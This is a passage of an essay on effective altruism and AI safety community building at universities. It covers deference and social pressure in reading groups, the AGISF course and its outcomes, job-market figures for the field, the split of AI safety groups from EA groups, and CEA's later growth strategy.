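Telling students to think for themselves is one obvious remedy, but hearing this advice often as he entered the field nearly drove Nanda out. Nanda, who was working at the AI company Anthropic when he wrote his account, thought it meant he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research was best. It seemed shameful to him to work on something because smarter people recommended it. He was anxious by temperament, and the task looked impossible because the smarter people disagreed.

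Nanda made progress by trying the work. He took a year out for three internships, knowing that he could still go into finance, and also took AGISF. A researcher at OpenAI told him that, like him, the researcher had started without clear views and had formed them gradually on the job. Nanda came to think that inside views mattered most for motivation and for doing good research. He was less convinced that they made people's beliefs more accurate, since it is not so hard to find someone who has thought about a question for longer. He compared forming an inside view to doing a PhD, which takes years, and thought that working out whether AGI threatens humanity was much harder than most thesis topics.

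That comparison gives some support to Banerjee's suspicion of newcomers without a background in AI who put AI safety first after one introductory course. But it also means that students who must choose a career soon will have to defer to somebody, whichever cause they choose. Nanda dealt with this by keeping what he thought by his own lights separate from what he thought after taking other people's opinions into account, and he used the second for big decisions. He advised community builders to say which of their beliefs were controversial and which they had taken from others, and said that they did not need their own inside views on hard technical questions.

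Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist with a master's degree in computer science who helped to organise EA Finland, had much more technical experience than most newcomers but still could not reach a view on AI risk. For years she avoided the question, first by saying that she knew too little about it and then by deciding that she was not talented enough to work on AI risk. Meanwhile, other people were deferring to her, and deference can spread doubt as easily as belief. One person told her that they took AI risk less seriously because she did not seem to think it was important.

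She decided to read until she either agreed or could explain why she disagreed. She finished two well-known books on the subject and took AGISF. She looked in the course's online chat for people who had worked in machine learning before they became interested in AI safety. Three replied. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had strongly influenced all three, but it had made her take the risk less seriously. Friends who supported AI safety mostly told her they had always thought it important, or that the arguments had convinced them at once.

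As the course went on, she spoke more in discussions and got warmer feedback from her EA friends. But after each meeting, she felt relieved that nobody had "noticed anything". She realised that she had been speaking as an "AI safety compatible" version of herself, who used the right terms and talked about what "we" should do. The arguments she heard changed the opinions she expressed in this role without changing her own. She was also afraid of concluding that EA was wrong about AI, because she might then have to leave a movement she liked. When she asked her EA friends, they said they would still be her friends if she gave up on the question. She decided that she had put the expectation of a coherent opinion on herself.

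Nobody in her account bullied or misled her. Social pressure can work through what people imagine others will think, so well-meaning organisers may not notice it. Her doubts also led to a correction in the AGISF curriculum. She objected that it described an AI system as "deceiving" its human evaluators when they had simply misjudged its behaviour, and Richard Ngo rewrote the passage. If she had kept hiding her doubts, the mistake might have stayed.

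### Discussion with peers at EA Cambridge

AGISF had less of the atmosphere that Banerjee disliked at retreats. Participants met online once a week and could read or talk to other people between meetings. A facilitator of the online introductory course thought this setting put little pressure on participants because they had no hierarchy or local community to impress. But both organisers and participants valued the new friendships for making the risks seem less like science fiction.

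Meeting sensible people who worry about AI risk could have removed a prejudice by giving participants a reason to read the arguments carefully. Someone who dismisses the risk because it sounds like a film has not assessed those arguments, and may have picked up the dismissal from friends or colleagues. One participant said the course had replaced "terminator scenarios" in their mind with a real research programme. But participants may also have agreed because they liked the people they met, which is not evidence about whether AI will be dangerous, or because disagreeing with new friends is uncomfortable. Either process would make participants say they were more concerned, as 42% of respondents did.

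The organisers also asked whether participants had felt comfortable contributing to discussions, and about 83% of respondents said yes. This suggests that shyness was not a problem for most respondents, but Hyvärinen became comfortable contributing while still uncomfortable saying what she thought. The ideas that still confused participants at the end included "inner alignment", the problem of ensuring that the goal a system learns matches the one its training rewards. Inner alignment is central to some of the main arguments for AI risk, so at least some participants probably finished the course relying on other people's judgement of it, though the organisers did not ask who relied on whom.

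A better survey would ask participants for a private estimate of the risk before the reading, after the reading and after the discussion. A rise after the discussion could come from either good arguments or social pressure. To help tell these apart, the organisers could randomly assign some facilitators to state their opinions at the start and others to withhold them. If participants in the first set of groups moved towards their facilitator's opinion but could explain the arguments no better than participants in the second, they would probably be deferring or seeking approval. Comparing anonymous answers with signed ones would help to distinguish deference from approval-seeking, because a person who sincerely trusts an expert has no reason to answer differently in private. The 2021 course had only about 33 groups, enough to detect a large effect but perhaps not a small one.

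Dewi Erwan's list of possible improvements to the course included a survey of what participants understood. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* (2023), first drafted some months before Banerjee's post, warned that members of reading groups based on the course might skim the texts, notice that they were confused and accept the conclusions anyway. It recommended reading during the meeting, asking a participant to summarise the argument, and checking whether people could argue well for and against it. It also told facilitators to invite disagreement and challenge bad ideas without setting out to persuade anyone.

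Participants who cannot yet judge an argument should be able to say so without embarrassment. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) recommended letting people say that they are deferring, and letting them work out a provisional judgement without having to change their minds because of it. Buck (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, suggested keeping a map of which steps in an argument one has taken on faith. An AGISF participant might write that they understand why a powerful system with the wrong goals would be dangerous, but are trusting the readings' claim that ordinary training could produce one. If everyone in a group of five wrote the same thing, the facilitator would know that the group's agreement on this step came from the curriculum, and could spend the next session on it.

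## Courses, separate AI safety groups and later changes in practice

Organisers who worried about social pressure could leave AI safety to a course such as AGISF and stop trying to build a community around it. In early 2022, when many organisers were considering turning their EA groups sharply towards AI, a Forum user argued for a similar approach to save them time. The user thought that fewer than 1% of a group's members could get jobs in AI safety, and that it was hard to sustain a community around work so few members could do. The user argued that organisers who cared most about AI should instead recruit people for particular jobs and help them qualify.

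The evidence came from Anthropic and the research organisation Redwood Research, which had each received about 100 applications per technical research post. The writer thought the two organisations would have hired more people if more applicants had been qualified. Students could take AGISF, get advice from the Global Challenges Project and attend workshops shared between universities. Together these would provide most of what a successful campus AI safety club could, and take much less of organisers' time.

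The 1% figure doesn't follow from the number of applications. If every post attracts 100 applications and each candidate applies for ten posts, there are only ten candidates per post, and 10% of candidates will get one. One organiser also replied that the advertisements had inflated the ratio. Most employers list specific subjects or years of experience, but these advertisements listed requirements such as broad knowledge of computer science and enthusiasm for learning more, so many people with little chance had applied. Another commenter defended the vague wording because strict requirements might put off talented people, and could think of three leaders in AI safety who had never started or never finished a degree.

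The first organiser added that general AI clubs do well at many universities even though good AI jobs are hard to get. They agreed that more groups should advertise AGISF, but thought students were more likely to get involved in something local and in person. A group could provide some in-person contact by holding weekly lunches for students taking the course online. This would cost little, though it would restore some of the social influence that an online course reduces.

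### Jobs in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, 600 of them in technical roles, according to EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*. Technical jobs had been growing by 21% a year and non-technical jobs by 30%, which comes to about 275 new jobs a year. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026. If they filled all the new jobs, roughly one in eight of them would be hired.

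The true odds may be better, since people leaving jobs also creates openings and some fellows complete more than one programme. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of AI safety and security vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board, or about 1,200 a year. So 1% looks too low for people who have finished a research programme, but most members of a student group never finish one. SPAR, a large programme, received 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people.

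The shortages in AI safety are mostly outside junior research. Weronika Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, found strong pipelines for young researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. In *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), 80,000 Hours lists research managers, executives, founders and communicators, and points out that good research managers need not be great researchers. MATS Research, which runs a research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that very selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out.

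Management was already near the top of the list of scarce skills that Hawking started from in 2022. A pipeline built that year around technical research jobs would have sent students towards what became the most crowded part of the field. But a broad student group would not have quickly eased the shortage of managers either, because 80,000 Hours wants executives who have already managed teams of thirty or more.

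### Separating AI safety from EA

Another response was to keep local groups but set up separate ones for AI safety. This would address one of Banerjee's complaints, since students who join an AI safety group know from the start which problem it is about. Bernardi had come to prefer work on single causes after hearing how students at the Cambridge fair saw EA. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had run Stanford's EA group and then helped set up MIT's AI safety group, reached a similar view in June 2023 by comparing the two kinds of group.

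At MIT, AI safety programmes drew about five times as many applications as EA programmes, with similar publicity. About two dozen students who had won or done very well in international competitions joined the AI safety programmes, while very few such students joined the EA ones. Graduate students and professors were also more interested in AI safety groups. Jeyapragasan argued that people can want to prevent an AI catastrophe without accepting EA's ideas about altruism. He also thought an AI safety group could more easily justify paying organisers or renting an office, because people did not expect it to be as frugal as a charity.

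His comparison shows what attracts technical students at a technical university, but not which group changes more careers, and he acknowledged that AI safety groups were too new for anyone to know. He also assumed that reducing AI risk was probably the best way to do good, which is one of the questions an EA group is supposed to leave open. Commenters worried that some recruits would end up making AI more powerful. Several knew people who had applied for jobs doing that alongside safety jobs, or had taken them when they could not find safety work.

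MacAskill wanted AI safety to be separate from EA for EA's sake. In a comment on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, he said he feared that AI safety would "end up eating EA". Global health and animal welfare had their own movements outside EA, but AI safety had largely developed within it. If AI safety had its own movement, EA could go back to asking how to do the most good and considering several answers. He thought this would still be valuable if AI progress slowed, AI risk stopped being neglected, or the case for AI safety turned out to be wrong.

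One commenter, who had come to prioritise AI safety through EA's principles, objected that EA should not push people out for reaching a particular answer. They thought EA could avoid being taken over by investing more in its basic ideas and habits of reasoning. Someone else asked what a separate movement would look like in practice.

Separation could also narrow debate. A student who thinks malaria is more urgent has a reason to argue the point in an EA group, but little reason to join an AI safety group. Jeyapragasan admitted that the AI safety groups he knew had emphasized careful reasoning less, and that raising it there felt slightly unnatural. The field may have the same weakness. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk lost some of academia's strengths when they built their own intellectual world.

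AI safety groups can also attract sceptics. An organiser at the University of Southern California reported in late 2022 that many members were still not convinced that AGI threatened human existence this century. They had joined for the technical problems and liked coding assignments best. The organiser planned to add more discussion of AGI and existential risk. This could improve debate or end it, depending on how facilitators treated members who remained unconvinced.

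Rob Gledhill, who worked on CEA's groups team, wanted both EA groups and separate AI safety groups, and thought each needed excellent organisers. In *Why EA Community building* (2023), he argued that work on the most important problems might go better if EAs were not an overwhelming majority of the people doing it, because they would rely less on trusting one another and pay more attention to outsiders' ideas. He wanted EA groups to say early on that many members' best guess was AI safety, and that they might be wrong. One reader objected that he made EA groups sound like a way of finding people for AI safety.

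### The Harvard and MIT groups

The AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, were an early test of separating AI safety groups from effective altruism groups. In autumn 2022 they grew from about 15 students who met weekly to read papers into two large organisations. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022) reports that their introductory course, adapted from AGISF, drew over 230 applicants. The organisers enrolled about 130 in 13 reading groups, and about 60 were still attending in early December.

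The organisers had advertised to advanced computer science and mathematics classes, presenting AI safety as an interesting technical problem that also happened to be important. They asked students to recommend the course to their friends. Nearly all the facilitators had done AI safety research, and many were doctoral students. The format of AGISF also changed, from seven 90-minute meetings to ten two-hour meetings, so that participants could eat and do the readings together before discussing them. The organisers thought this greatly improved comprehension and discussion.

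The course kept 60 of its 130 participants (46%), a modest result given how much support it had. The dropout rate was higher at MIT, where the course started later and had no office, and fewer friends took it together. The organisers realised that many participants had left before week seven, which covered the inner workings of neural networks, material that those who stayed often liked best. Some may therefore have left because the course took too long to become technical, and others because they disagreed with its argument, but the attendance figures do not show who left for which reason.

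The groups' experience partly supports the argument against campus communities. More than a dozen people each worked over ten hours a week on the programmes, the office and two retreats, or at least 120 hours a week in total. Few universities could match that effort, and the online course would have needed little local work. But the groups offered experienced facilitators and research mentors, whom a busy organiser could not have provided by forwarding an advertisement.

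The separate AI safety groups kept the practices that had troubled EA's critics. Their organisers gave special attention to the keenest and most skilled participants and introduced them to professionals. They judged their retreats unusually effective, partly because several people left saying they were much more likely to pursue careers in AI safety. Banerjee had used a similar measure when he judged his own retreat a failure.

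### What became of the Cambridge course's students

In 2022 EA Cambridge received 450 applications for AGISF's technical course and offered 342 places, at a cost of about £440 each. BlueDot Impact, which later took over the course, judged from the participants' application forms that 18 were already working on AI safety when they applied. In early 2024 it searched for all the participants online, sent them a survey and counted 123 who were working on AI safety roughly full-time. This is 36% of the 342, although BlueDot gives it as 37%.

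This is better evidence than the 2021 survey because it counts jobs rather than intentions. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot thought the course had helped them enter the field sooner and do better work. The other 20 had planned different careers or had no plans. BlueDot believed that most of these 20 would not otherwise have entered the field, although it counted all 20 in its conclusion.

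The 342 places cost about £150,000. That is about £7,500 for each additional person if all 20 entered because of the course, or about £13,700 if only 11 did, a bare majority. Neither figure accounts for the course's help to the other 85, some of whom might have given up without it.

BlueDot was evaluating its own work, and nobody can tell from these figures how many participants would have entered the field anyway. AI safety was growing quickly, and people who apply for a course in it are much more likely than most to look for a job in the field. Bernardi, who had helped run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take such courses because they are already interested, so organisers can never know which later steps the courses caused. Even if the course caused someone to enter the field, their employer might otherwise have hired somebody equally good.

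A comparison with applicants who did not get places would help with the first of these problems. Thomas-Walters recommends comparing people just above and just below a programme's cut-off, who are probably similar in ability and interest. The 2022 course had 108 applicants without offers. If those who narrowly missed a place entered the field almost as often as those who narrowly got one, the course probably made little difference to whether people near the cut-off entered. The comparison would not measure any effect on the strongest applicants.

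Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety training programmes in September 2026, including two in Cambridge, and found that none had published such a comparison. By then BlueDot had raised $35 million. It advertised that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the phrase or explaining how it got the figure. Its 2024 account of the Cambridge course was more informative, because it included the number of participants and how BlueDot had counted them.

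BlueDot has fixed several weaknesses in the course. EA Cambridge struggled to find facilitators, sometimes messaging acquaintances at the last minute, and often did not know who had attended. BlueDot now employs facilitators who each lead five to ten groups, and it tests candidates in a mock discussion before hiring them. It also tracks attendance and breaks up groups when too few people come. It gives its courses what it calls a compelling narrative, which should make them easier to follow but might make it harder for beginners to notice where the argument is weak.

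### What changed after 2022

AI safety groups were already spreading before FTX collapsed in November 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. Oxford had a group by early 2022, and Harvard announced its own in June. One organiser counted 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activities that summer and about 30 by November. Harvard and MIT had also recruited their 230 applicants that autumn, so neither event can explain why separate groups first appealed to students. Hawking's criticism came early enough to have had some influence, but organisers mostly said they set up AI safety groups because technical students wanted to join.

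Later growth probably owed more to news about AI. Applications to SPAR, a programme run by Kairos, which supports AI safety groups, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months of 2026. Many applicants said that recent events in AI had made them interested. Money also helped, and in September 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for the next two years. By then it supported over 100 organisers a semester, up from 15, and had identified about 80 people who took full-time AI safety jobs after its programmes.

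The FTX collapse had a clearer effect on EA. It removed money that groups had expected, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried, EA's most celebrated donor, of fraud. Engagement with most of CEA's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024. Competition with AI safety groups may have caused some of that fall. Jeyapragasan had expected the scandal to put off top students more than it did, and found that most saw it as a story about cryptocurrency. He cited a survey in which only 20% of people who had heard of EA had also heard of FTX.

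Funders and support organisations have since formalised much of the separation. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To* (2024) reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had set up a new organisation to support AI safety groups and spun it off. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university funding programme and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos. It had already passed EA groups to CEA. Open Philanthropy said that organisers needed more active support than it could give, and that it still thought their work extremely valuable. This carried out part of MacAskill's proposal, but Open Philanthropy did not present it as a response to his worry or to Banerjee's criticism.

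CEA's own changes are closer to what the critics asked for. In spring 2024 McCurdy published guidance on potential pitfalls in university community building. CEA also did more to evaluate its programmes and began giving a few universities more intensive help. The main criticisms cannot have prompted CEA's mentoring for organisers, which began earlier, in 2021, but they may have affected what mentors taught.

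Some groups renamed the introductory fellowship. *EA Groups Should Rename Intro Fellowships for Better Clarity* argued that most groups should do so because "fellowship" sounded religious to some students and too prestigious for a reading group. Louisiana State University's group had switched to "IDEA Program", Georgia Tech's used "seminar", and an organiser at Oxford reported that its group had done the same. CEA still used "introductory fellowships" in its figures for 2025. Renaming the course may prevent a bad first impression but doesn't change how facilitators treat participants who disagree.

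Much of the activity in Cambridge, UK, is now presented as AI safety rather than effective altruism. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub was looking for organisers in July 2023 and advertised the third round of MARS, its part-time research programme, in May 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* index. Meridian Cambridge launched online lectures on AI safety in June 2025. In London, LASR Labs was recruiting in August 2026 for its next research programme, which takes 12 to 16 people at a time. Students who would once have come to AI safety through an EA group can now go straight to a specialist programme.

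### CEA's return to growth

CEA also wants EA to grow again. In *CEA is growing again*, Angelina Li (2026) reported that engagement had risen by 20 to 25% in 2025 at every level, from people exploring EA to those in influential jobs. The number of people who finished an introductory course rose from about 650 to 700 at the university groups that received lighter support from CEA, and from 113 to 235 at the universities that received more intensive support.

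CEA still counts highly engaged members. Their number rose from about 200 to 275 in the first set of groups and from 36 to 84 in the second, increases of about 38% and 133%. CEA listed these increases as 135% and 233%, apparently because it calculated the new totals as percentages of the old ones. It told staff to put real impact before targets, and held back from promoting a jobs and opportunities board that it did not think was ready. It also tried a four-day course instead of the usual eight-week one and thought it promising. Ashley Lin had wanted that kind of speed in 2021, and Banerjee had warned about its effect on people's judgement.

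In May 2026 Harri Besceli, a former member of CEA's groups team, argued in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* that the emphasis on growth was part of what was wrong with EA. He wrote that a funnel leads people towards answers that organisers have already chosen, so that "How can I do the most good?" stops being a real question. Besceli had run CEA's grants for community builders from 2018 to 2021 and had judged groups mainly by members who went on to promising jobs. He now thought judging them this way had been a mistake, because it gave organisers a strong reason to push people towards careers that CEA would recognise as valuable, even while they were supposed to give impartial advice.

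This is some of the best evidence for Hawking's claim about targets, because it comes from the person who applied the measure. It also weakens James's reply that organisers were not trying hard to meet a target. But Besceli could not tell how much the incentive had changed what organisers did, and he was describing grants made before the 2022 boom. He also thought that people whose real aim was to recruit for AI safety should do so openly, which is an argument for separate groups.

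McCurdy, who now led CEA's work on growth, replied that a question nobody acts on helps no one. She said CEA needed measures to find out whether people were acting, although every measure had flaws and people could end up pursuing the measure itself. She asked for evidence of where CEA's work was harming the community. Another commenter compared EA to science teaching, where a teacher can explain what scientists have found and still encourage students to question it. When someone asked whether EA's answers were as well established as those of cell biology, the commenter conceded that economics might be a better comparison.

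Others thought growth was worth the risk if EA was doing good, or that there was less time for debate because advanced AI was expected sooner. One person worried that EA might become mainly a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic, and gave this as another reason not to judge student groups by the jobs their members get. Someone replied that Anthropic accounted for only a tiny share of the jobs 80,000 Hours recommended.
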